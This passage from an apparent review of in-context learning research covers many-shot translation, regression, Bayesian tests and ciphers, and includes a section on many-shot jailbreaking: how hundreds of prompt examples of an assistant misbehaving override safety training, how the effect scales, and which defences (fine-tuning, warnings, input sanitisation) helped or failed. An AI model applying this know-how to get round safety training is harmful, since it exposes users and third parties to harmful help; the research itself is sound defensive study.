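For many-shot prompting, the main practical question is whether translation keeps improving as the number of examples grows into the thousands. Kalamang has too few sentences to test this fully. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, used Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with more data. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Nemotron 8B with million-token context windows, and repeatedly doubled the amount of example text from 128 tokens to about a million.

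Salim and colleagues compared four kinds of material. The first was ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese. The second was a set of instructions with answers, which earlier researchers had machine-translated into these languages. The other two were Javanese and Sundanese sentences paired with either English or Indonesian translations, which Salim's team had produced with GPT-5. They then tested translation in both directions on a separate set of sentences and averaged most results over five runs.

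Examples raised chrF++ by about 0.04 on average, apparently on a 0-to-1 scale, which would be 4 points on the usual 0-to-100 scale. Most of the gain came early, and scores levelled off at around 16,000 to 66,000 tokens. They fell once the examples filled between half and all of the context window. The decline was worst for Qwen, which sometimes scored the same as it did without examples, or lower. Qwen's answers also became much longer near the context limit, which suggests that it had stopped handling the prompt normally. Cutting the answers short made little difference to the scores.

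Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had earlier found large gains from hundreds of examples, including in translation. Salim and colleagues note that such studies usually draw the examples and the test sentences from the same source, which makes the examples more helpful than they would be in practice. Their own examples came from a different source, which may partly explain their small gains. This explanation is also consistent with Gemini's large gains from the 400 Kalamang training sentences.

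The parallel sentences gave the best results and the web text by far the worst. But the instructions and answers, which contained no translations, did about as well as at least one of the two sets of parallel sentences. They had about twice as much target-language text for the same number of tokens, which could have made up for the missing translations.

This result makes more sense if the models already knew some Javanese and Sundanese from training and the examples helped them use that knowledge, which is closer to task recognition than to task learning. Text in only one language does not directly show what its words mean in another, so it would be surprising if the models had learned the languages from the prompt. Models know little Kalamang from training, and translations of individual words are among the most useful things a Kalamang prompt can contain.

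## Why many examples can override safety training

Many examples in a prompt of an assistant behaving badly make further bad behaviour more likely, even in a language model trained to refuse. This effect is called many-shot jailbreaking. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that more safety training delayed the effect but didn't remove it. A 2025 study largely suppressed it in a small model, but only tested prompts about as long as those used in training.

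### Claude 2.0 in 2024

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and treat users decently. A jailbreak is any input that gets around it. Anil and colleagues studied three kinds of unwanted behaviour in Claude 2.0: complying with harmful requests, answering as a malevolent personality would, and insulting people who asked harmless questions. Five examples in the prompt had no effect, while 256 produced the behaviour consistently. For harmful requests, the share of bad replies was still rising at the longest prompts they tried, nearly 70,000 tokens.

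A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code and a public benchmark, HarmBench, and reached the same conclusions. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral also adopted the malevolent personalities, so the effect was not peculiar to Anthropic's training. All these models date from 2023, so the results do not show how current models behave.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the prompt, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a bad reply. This result and the power law that bad replies share with ordinary question-answering both suggest that the effect is a form of in-context learning.

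Developers want a model to learn from hundreds of examples of how to sort bank customers' messages, but to ignore hundreds of examples of an assistant doing harm. Anil and colleagues warn that if the model learns from both through the same internal mechanisms, it may be difficult to protect it without weakening its ordinary in-context learning.

### Topics missing from the examples

The model seems to do more than find the most similar example and copy its reply, because examples can also affect requests on topics they don't cover. Anil and colleagues tested this with requests on a topic that was absent from the examples. Examples from a single other topic had no effect, but when the examples covered a range of other topics, the model behaved about as badly as when they matched the request. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern for most of the topics they tried.

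When examples on some topics lead a model to comply with a request on another, the model cannot be copying the closest reply, because that reply does not answer the request. Only the assistant's compliance carries over. Examples from a single topic fit an assistant that is lax only about that topic as well as they fit one that complies with everything. Examples from several topics rule out the first possibility. No single example can do this, which suggests that the model combines evidence from several.

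A looser kind of lookup could still contribute, because a varied set is more likely to include a topic close to the missing one, and the model could give extra weight to examples on that topic. Anil and colleagues did not measure how similar the topics were.

The result is also better evidence for task recognition than for task learning. Pretraining text contains plenty of rude and reckless writing, so the model can already produce it, and the examples only have to make it the most likely continuation.

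### What further training changed

Safety training could change the power law by raising the intercept *C*, reducing the exponent *α* or raising the floor *K*. Raising the intercept alone does not protect a model against prompts of every length.

Anil and colleagues fitted this curve at several points during ordinary post-training. Both supervised learning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent or significantly changed the floor. The trained model was less likely to behave badly when given no examples, but adding examples still weakened its resistance at about the same rate as before.

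They then trained models specifically against the effect. Supervised training taught the model to give good replies after up to ten bad examples, and they tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, which used a smaller model, training penalised bad replies to similar prompts. Again the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. In Anthropic's announcement, Anil and colleagues write that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

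How much a delay protects a model depends on the length of its context window. If *K* = 0 and *α* = 0.5, the number of examples needed to reach a given loss grows with the square of *C*. Commercial windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million, making room for 250 times as many examples. Training would have to multiply *C* by about 16, the square root of 250, to offset that growth. Halving the exponent would do far more, because an attack that took 256 examples would then need 65,536, too many for a million-token window even at 25 tokens each.

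Fine-tuning can flatten an in-context learning curve. The supervised training data also contained prompts with examples of good behaviour. After enough training, adding such examples no longer made good replies more likely, presumably because the model already gave them without examples. The curve for bad behaviour stayed steep because the model's usual replies were still far from the behaviour in the examples. Anil and colleagues accept that a different kind of training might work better, but expect it to be hard to do without side effects.

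### A lower prior on bad behaviour

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their Bayesian law, in which each example raises the odds of a task the model already knows. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, using harmful requests and three personality tests. The trained version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior of both versions levelled off near its maximum. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction training changes how likely a behaviour is initially and leaves the model's knowledge of it intact.

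A low prior can explain why five examples have no noticeable effect and 256 have a large one. Suppose the odds of bad behaviour start at one in a million and each example multiplies them by 1.1. Five examples raise the odds by only 61%, but 145 examples make them even, and 256 multiply them by about 40 billion. If safety training made the behaviour another thousand times less likely, reaching even odds would take about 217 examples instead of 145.

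A model that keeps improving over hundreds of examples may therefore only be recognising a task it already knows, if training has made that task very unlikely and each example is weak evidence for it. This explanation fits suppressed behaviour better than it fits a task like Banking-77, where no developer has trained the model to avoid the right label.

On the Bayesian view, no finite amount of this kind of training can rule out a behaviour. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that if a model does Bayesian inference over its prompt, then for any behaviour it is capable of, some long enough prompt will elicit it. But real context windows are finite, so a low enough prior could still protect a model in practice.

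Training can also change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues further trained their small transformers, which had learned to predict sequences from five random processes, on only one of those processes. A modest amount of this training shifted the prior towards the favoured process, and the shift was abrupt once the amount passed a threshold. More training also made the models worse at predicting the other four. Larger models needed more of it before they stopped learning the other processes from examples. Arora and colleagues suggest that models can still learn unwanted behaviour after instruction training because there is so little of it compared with pretraining.

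They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one output over another. It changed the models' knowledge of the processes more than supervised training did, but it also damaged their knowledge of the favoured process. A developer who trained hard enough to erase an unwanted behaviour might therefore also lose some wanted behaviour.

These estimates of priors are uncertain. On the small transformers, the average error of the fitted laws rose from about 0.03 before the extra training to 0.07 after supervised training and 0.08 after preference optimisation. The lower prior in Llama is consistent with the higher intercept in Claude 2.0, although the two results come from different models and formulas.

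### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery report that fine-tuning can reduce the slope after all. Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study. The pair fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 training examples. Some were prompts containing 8 to 65 demonstrations of bad behaviour, followed by an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a small set of number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning.

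The bad behaviour in training was of two kinds, answering harmful questions and insulting the user. For testing, they used new examples from the same two collections and two further collections of harmful requests that the model had not trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply was appropriate:

| Test | Bad examples in the prompt | Appropriate before fine-tuning | Appropriate after |
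|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, collection used in training | 48 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 48 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 28 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 48 | 4% | 100% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the other judge, gave nearly the same figures. The original model was especially easy to prompt into giving insults. It replied appropriately 98% of the time without examples, 58% with four examples and 4% with 48.

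A model that doesn't give a bad reply after 48 examples can still give one after more, so the slope of the loss on bad replies as examples are added is more informative than these percentages. For insults, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, so adding examples no longer made insults more likely. The slopes also became slightly positive on the two collections that were new to the model, but the slope for harmful requests from the training collection was still −0.011.

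Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that on this last collection, bad replies would begin to return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length, but Llama 3.1 8B can read 128,000 tokens, so such a prompt would fit easily. If their estimate is right, fine-tuning delayed the effect on this collection, much as Anil and colleagues found for Claude 2.0. Fine-tuning did better on the other three collections.

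The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. The table compares the supervised training that each aimed at many-shot jailbreaking.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Bad examples per prompt in training | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Bad examples per prompt in the test | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
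| Effect on the slope | Little or none | Much flatter, and close to zero or positive in three of four tests |

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of formats in their training prompts for their result, and say that without it the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length seems at least as likely an explanation. Anil and colleagues tested their model with up to three times as many examples as its training prompts contained, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the training range. Joo and Klabjan's small regression transformers also did much worse on prompts more than twice as long as those in training. Neither jailbreaking study varied length and format separately.

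To find out whether the slope stays flat, researchers would need to train larger models on prompts with a few dozen examples and test them on prompts with several hundred. An 8-billion-parameter model is an easy test, since larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned bad behaviour from fewer examples. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn downwards in longer prompts, but argue that training on longer prompts might then fix it.

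The slopes were even flatter when the researchers also trained the model to predict some of the bad replies inside the prompt. They wanted the model to distinguish more sharply between its own replies and those of the fictional assistant. They abandoned this method because it might have taught the model the bad behaviour, though their tests found no sign of that.

### Effects on ordinary in-context learning

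A defence is of little use if it works by making the model ignore all examples. To check for this, Ackerman and Panickssery used a task that the model can only do by learning from the prompt. Each example pairs a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of 16 labels, "even" or "odd", and the prompt does not explain how the two strings correspond. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

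In this model, training weakened the effect of bad examples without weakening the effect of these harmless ones. This is evidence against the worry that reducing one effect must reduce the other, but it comes from a single artificial task, and the training data included other number puzzles specifically to protect this ability. The experiment did not cover classification with dozens of labels, translation from reference material, or any task with hundreds of examples, which are the main uses of many-shot prompting.

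Other side effects were small. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. But in long, ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, and they think more varied training conversations would correct this.

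Activation steering had a worse trade-off. Ackerman and Panickssery tried it at many layers and strengths and found that weak steering did nothing against the bad examples, while strong steering also disrupted harmless in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues' belief model treats steering as a change in the prior, so even steering without side effects might only have increased the number of bad examples needed to override safety training.

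### Defences that change the prompt

A developer can also alter or block a prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences on Claude 2.0, using prompts with 205 bad examples and one category of harmful request. Without a defence, the model complied 61% of the time. Adding warnings before and after the prompt reduced this to 2%, while adding examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests reduced it only to 54%. Results with shorter prompts were similar.

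The Bayesian law may explain why the refusals had so little effect. They are the same kind of evidence as the bad examples, so a handful of them would barely offset 205 bad ones. A warning works differently because it is an instruction about how to treat the examples. Post-training also teaches models to follow written instructions, so one sentence of warning may influence the model more than many demonstrations.

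These tests do not show whether a warning still works in much longer prompts. If it acts like a lower prior, its protection would eventually wear off too. Anil and colleagues also did not measure the warnings' side effects. A model given a warning with every prompt might refuse more harmless requests or make less use of helpful examples. The researchers call for testing this trade-off before anyone relies on the method.

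When Anthropic announced the findings in April 2024, it had already told other developers about the problem and put some protections in place. Anil and colleagues report more success with classifying and modifying prompts than with fine-tuning. They note that a shorter context window would prevent the effect entirely, but users would lose the other benefits of long prompts.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested input sanitisation, in which the software hosting the model strips the user's text of the special markers that show who is speaking. With the original Llama model, sanitisation raised the share of appropriate replies to at least 99% on all three collections of harmful requests. On insults, the share reached only 27% when judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% when judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Combining sanitisation with fine-tuning raised these figures to 99% and 98%.

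They suspect that sanitisation worked so well partly because a small model has trouble following a dialogue without the usual markers, so sanitisation may help larger models less. It also depends on whoever runs the model to apply it, and once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Fine-tuning is kept in the weights, but a user who can train the model can undo it.

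### What developers reported in 2026

Developers describe a new model's tests and risks in a system card. Two system cards from September 2026 report extensive jailbreak tests, but neither gives results by the number of examples in the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists long context among the capability tests and has no entry for many-shot jailbreaking. In some of its safety tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards a harmful outcome.

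The card also describes tests with automated attackers. One, from the security company Gray Swan, tried to get information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions (ones whose answers have both legitimate and harmful applications). It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", but does not show how robustness changes with length. Its main tests use a fixed set of adversarial prompts and attackers that adapt over several turns. In the adaptive test, a model given *n* attempts succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests,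 compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model could do well in tests that use long conversations and still be vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking. In a real conversation, the model writes the earlier replies itself, so if it refuses from the start, it never builds up a record of bad behaviour to continue. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains the bad replies from the beginning.

The automated attackers may have tried long lists of examples, in which case the high refusal rates would partly measure resistance to this attack. Developers also have defences outside the model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without its product classifiers, which it says make harmful help much harder to obtain. Current systems may therefore resist many-shot jailbreaking well, but published results do not show whether training has flattened the curve or only raised its starting point. To settle this, a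 developer would have to publish the probability of a bad reply at several prompt lengths, as Anil and colleagues did for Claude 2.0.

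## Whether the explanations from small models hold in large ones

Pretrained language models can do regression from examples in a prompt, and in 2024 the best came close to least squares on simple linear functions. But they behave less like gradient descent and Bayesian inference than small transformers do. When their training provides no answer or the wrong one, they can still learn from the prompt, though often only a little and not reliably.

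### Regression with numbers written as text

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models much the same task as Garg and colleagues' toy models, without any training for it. Each prompt listed 50 examples as text, with the value of each feature followed by the output, and ended with a new input. The inputs came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the hidden weights were random numbers between 0 and 100. In one test the input had three features, but only one of them affected the output:

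| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The outputs in this test have an average size of about 40, so Claude 3 Opus was off by about a third of a percent. Vacareanu and colleagues rounded the inputs to two decimal places, which alone would cause an average error of about 0.12. So linear regression was probably as accurate as the data allowed, and Claude 3 Opus was nearly as accurate.

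This test requires little aggregation, because once a model has found the feature that matters, it can calculate the weight from a single example by dividing the output by that feature. However, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 also beat a nearest-neighbour method on all four linear datasets, including one in which two features mattered. Copying the outputs of similar examples therefore does not explain their accuracy.

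Claude 3 Opus also beat nearest neighbours and gradient boosting on five nonlinear formulas. Three came from a well-known statistical benchmark, and Vacareanu and colleagues invented the other two so that the models were less likely to have seen them. On one of the invented formulas, a rising line with waves added, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The standard methods used their default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

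The language models struggled when the outputs came from neural networks with random weights, though they generally still did better than simple baselines such as predicting the average. Knowledge from training could explain why they did better on lines, waves and powers. Those functions are common in textbooks and code, while the function a random network computes is unlikely to appear in either.

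To see how quickly the models learned, Vacareanu and colleagues added up each model's errors as the number of examples, *n*, grew. This running total grows in a straight line if the error stays constant, as √*n* if the error falls as 1/√*n*, and as log *n* if it falls as 1/*n*. On the two linear tasks in this test, the logarithm fitted Claude 3 Opus best and a straight line fitted Mistral 7B best, so the smaller model hardly improved. Picking the best of three curves is a crude test, especially over short runs, but in a separate experiment GPT-4 also kept improving from 20 examples to 500.

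The features in these prompts had no names, so the models could not use facts about the world. If the features had been a house's size and location and the output its price, a model could have made a decent guess without any examples. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) addresses this distinction between recalling knowledge and learning from examples when language models do regression.

### Whether a prompt acts like fine-tuning

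A model can do regression well without using gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that attention can carry out a gradient step on a small regression problem. Dai and colleagues (2023) made the much stronger claim that, in real language models, demonstrations in a prompt have the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the proofs do not support the stronger claim. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, and the experiments use toy models trained only on regression prompts, so neither shows what a model learns from ordinary text.

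Some of Shen and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They point out that more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which is far from true of LLaMA 7B. But a model could do the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where few entries would be zero. They also point out that the construction divides by the number of examples, which fixed weights cannot contain. But ordinary softmax attention does this division because it takes an average.

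Shen and colleagues' objection about order is stronger. Standard gradient descent ignores the order of the examples. When they gave LLaMA 7B eight news classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when they used variants of fine-tuning whose results can depend on order. This rules out an exact match between in-context learning and gradient descent in short prompts, but it is weaker evidence about long prompts, where Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters less.

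Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on one to eight examples, changing either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and compared the ten most likely next tokens with those from prompting. Fine-tuning and prompting had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on news classification was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, and prompting achieved accuracy comparable to the latter with only a few examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognises a task it has already learned, while fine-tuning on so few examples overfits.

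In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, who had measured whether demonstrations change the output of each attention layer in the same direction as fine-tuning does. A score of 1 means the changes have the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Deutch and colleagues showed that the original way of scaling the vectors could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

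After correcting this, they compared a trained model of 1.3 billion parameters with an untrained one. On a film review dataset, the trained model had a similarity score of 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so similarity this low is no evidence that in-context learning works like fine-tuning. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained model scored much higher on one dataset (0.31 against 0.05) but about the same as the untrained model on two others. Some similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning may therefore be real, but the two are far from a match.

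The direction of information flow between layers is another reason to expect in-context learning to differ from fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, but in fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning that updates each layer using only a prediction made from that layer's own output. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but both scores were still low.

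These experiments do not rule out the weaker claim that a language model takes gradient steps on some small internal problem, such as regression on features it has computed from the text. Shen and colleagues tried a few likely locations for such a problem but could not search the whole model.

In a looser sense, any prompt can be described as changing the weights. If demonstrations change a layer's input from *a* to *a*′, multiplying *a*′ by the layer's matrix *W* gives the same result as multiplying *a* by *W* + Δ*W*, where

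Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*a*)

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding context to a transformer block's input has the same effect on its output as a particular change to the block's weights. This equivalence holds for any change in the input, including one that makes the answer worse. To support the claim that in-context learning works by gradient descent, researchers would have to show that these weight changes reduce the error on the demonstrations step by step, as gradient descent does.

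### A test of Bayesian learning with coin flips

Coin flips are useful for testing the Bayesian account because the correct answer is easy to calculate. If every possible bias is equally likely at first, then after *h* heads in *n* flips the probability of heads on the next flip is

(*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After two heads in three flips, the learner's probability of heads is 3/5. Suppose it uses that probability to invent a fourth flip and treats the result as data. Its probability of heads rises to 4/6 after an invented head and falls to 3/6 after an invented tail. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before the invented flip.

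An invented flip contains no information about the coin, so it must leave the learner's prediction unchanged on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A learner that moved to 0.70 after an invented head and 0.55 after an invented tail would average 0.64, so it would have become more confident of heads without any evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. They gave each model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and checked whether its average prediction drifted. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100, departures from that range were more common. With numbers from a normal distribution in place of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed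 in the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on text about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

As the number of observed flips increased, uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to that rate.

Falck and colleagues' tests show that these models do not learn ideally from flips of a coin with a fixed bias, but they do not establish the broader conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small errors accumulate when a model generates a long sequence. If it has a 1% chance of an error at each flip, it has a 63% chance of at least one within 100 flips. The tests also assume that order is irrelevant, which is true of coin flips but not of most text, so a Bayesian learner that expected patterns in the sequence could fail them.

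### Updating in the right direction by the wrong amount

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models update their predictions roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and reached a more favourable conclusion. All their models initially favoured heads when predicting coin flips. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Examples of flips changed their predictions much more than the stated bias did. Three flips helped noticeably, although 100 were not enough to match the true bias fully. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

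Their estimates of how much weight the models give to older flips suggest that this conclusion is too generous. The table gives the fitted discount *γ*, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips each time a new one is added, and the effective number of recent flips, 1/(1 − *γ*).

| Model | *γ* before instruction training | Flips that count | *γ* after | Flips that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
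| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

A learner whose estimate depends mainly on the last two flips is Bayesian only in a weak sense. The coin's bias changed halfway through this experiment, which may have led the models to discount older flips. But if they discount older flips as heavily when the bias is fixed, most of the examples in a long list would do little to improve their predictions.

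Heavy discounting is also compatible with some of Falck and colleagues' results. A discounting learner passes the averaging test because the increases and decreases in its predictions still cancel out, but some uncertainty remains no matter how many flips it sees. This would help explain why uncertainty shrank slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. It does not explain Mistral 7B, whose uncertainty shrank at nearly the right rate in Falck and colleagues' tests despite a *γ* of 0.69 in the other study.

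In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion weights, showing them one coin flip per turn of a conversation. Larger models were better at distinguishing between coins with different biases. But small models often gave probabilities too close to 50%, and large ones often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 100%.

The prompt may have contributed to this overshooting, because it asked the model to predict the next flip. Always predicting heads is the most accurate strategy for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, so the model could have given "heads" a high probability even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly.

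A second task avoids this ambiguity. The models were given film ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types, with the titles replaced by arbitrary labels. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but they did not reliably use this to predict the user's next rating accurately. In an ideal Bayesian learner, the prediction follows directly from the probabilities of the types.

### Reversed labels

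A model can recall little from training that would help it with coin flips or with regression on unnamed numbers. Reversed labels are a harder test, because what the model learned in training would lead it to the wrong answer. The demonstrations label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", and a model that follows them has to do the same for a new review.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight datasets at many points during the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions both alternated between following the demonstrations and giving the usual labels, but the larger version followed the demonstrations more often. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently gave the usual labels.

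The changes could be extreme. In another test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to work out 68 − 60 instead of continuing the sequence with 4. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks with the usual labels was stable throughout.

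A single training step hardly changed the results, so the swings were not just noise from one update to the next. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which one the model uses.

These results make it risky to generalise from a single released model. If its developers had stopped training slightly earlier or later, the same test could have supported the opposite conclusion about whether large models learn from examples. The swings were only weakly correlated between datasets, so a checkpoint that followed reversed labels on one dataset could ignore them on another. Raventós and colleagues' regression models also contained two competing solutions, but with enough varied tasks, more training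 moved them steadily towards the general one.

### Substitution ciphers

In the reversed-label test, the model can still interpret the reviews. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) made the inputs unfamiliar as well by replacing some of the words. In the consistent version, every "school" might become "apple", so a model could in principle work out the code from the examples. In the control version, each occurrence of a word gets a different random replacement, so there is no code to find. Any advantage of the consistent version must therefore come from something the model learned from the prompt.

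The advantage of the consistent cipher was usually small. With 20 examples, four models with 7 to 9 billion weights scored 3 to 8 points higher with it on two sets of reviews. The table shows the advantage for Llama 3.1 8B as the number of examples increased. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it chooses what a pronoun refers to.

| Dataset | 5 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
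|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 4.7 points | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Fang and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of task learning. The advantage shows that the model learned something new, but the model may not have decoded the cipher. If "today" replaces "love" in every review, the model only has to learn that reviews containing "today" are usually positive. Fang and colleagues also chose examples that shared replaced words with the test review, which makes this shortcut easier.

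The pattern in the table fits the shortcut of associating words with labels. This shortcut is enough to classify reviews, where the consistent cipher's advantage grew with more examples, but it is much less useful for completing a passage or resolving a pronoun, where the advantage stayed small. Qwen2.5 7B is an exception, with an advantage of 9.5 points on HellaSwag, so it may have recovered some of the meaning. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was more accurate overall but gained no more from the consistent cipher, so the extra size seems to have helped it read the damaged text rather than learn the cipher.

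### Structures that models represent but struggle to use

A model can also pick up a structure from the prompt without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used random walks through unrelated words on a hidden grid, as in the experiment whose results other researchers had attributed to copying. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the words' internal vectors came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

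The models reliably named a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. Their internal vectors resembled the grid equally well in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. A model that could use the grid would only need to find the right position. The open models did poorly, getting at most about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, some got more than 75% right, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The models' internal vectors for the words also resembled the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. The strongest commercial reasoning models, which can work through the problem in writing, did better but were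 still unreliable.

A toy model trained on regression has to use what it has learned at the same position where it learned it. Its training never requires it to apply a hidden vector *w* to another kind of question, so success in regression does not show that a model can learn a structure from a prompt and reason with it.

### Formal languages

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested in-context learning on tasks from the theory of formal languages, in which the answer depends on an exact rule about strings of symbols. Simple rules of this kind include whether a string has an even number of ones, and harder ones include whether its brackets balance. The experiments in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* cover four language models, nine families of tasks, several styles of prompt and up to 100 examples, with 1.89 million predictions from each model.

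Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. With many examples, it depended little on which model de Wynter used, how the prompt was worded or how the examples were distributed. But accuracy remained sensitive to test inputs that differed from the examples, especially when the models reasoned step by step, and it varied between tasks that are formally similar. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but has a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

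This conclusion is reasonable for the tasks and models in the study, but the failures do not show that large models differ from small ones, since Naim and colleagues' toy transformers also failed outside their training range. The uneven results across similar tasks are stronger evidence against a general procedure, because a learner that works out rules from examples should do about equally well on similar rules.

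Niu (2025) similarly argues in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Why large models behave differently

The most important difference between the small models and large ones is probably the training data. Every prompt in Garg and colleagues' training set was a new regression problem, so the toy model could do well only by learning from the examples. Ordinary text rarely has this form, and recalling a fact or copying a phrase is often more useful for predicting the next word. A language model need not develop a pure learning algorithm if these methods already reduce its error.

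The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and varied how diverse the functions were (*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*). With little diversity, the transformers learned only functions like those in training, but with more, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. Dong and colleagues' results on tables of numbers suggest that the same is true of language models.

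Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that including many rare and extreme tasks in training helps a model identify the right task when prompts differ from its training data. However, it makes the model generalise worse, especially when it has few examples.

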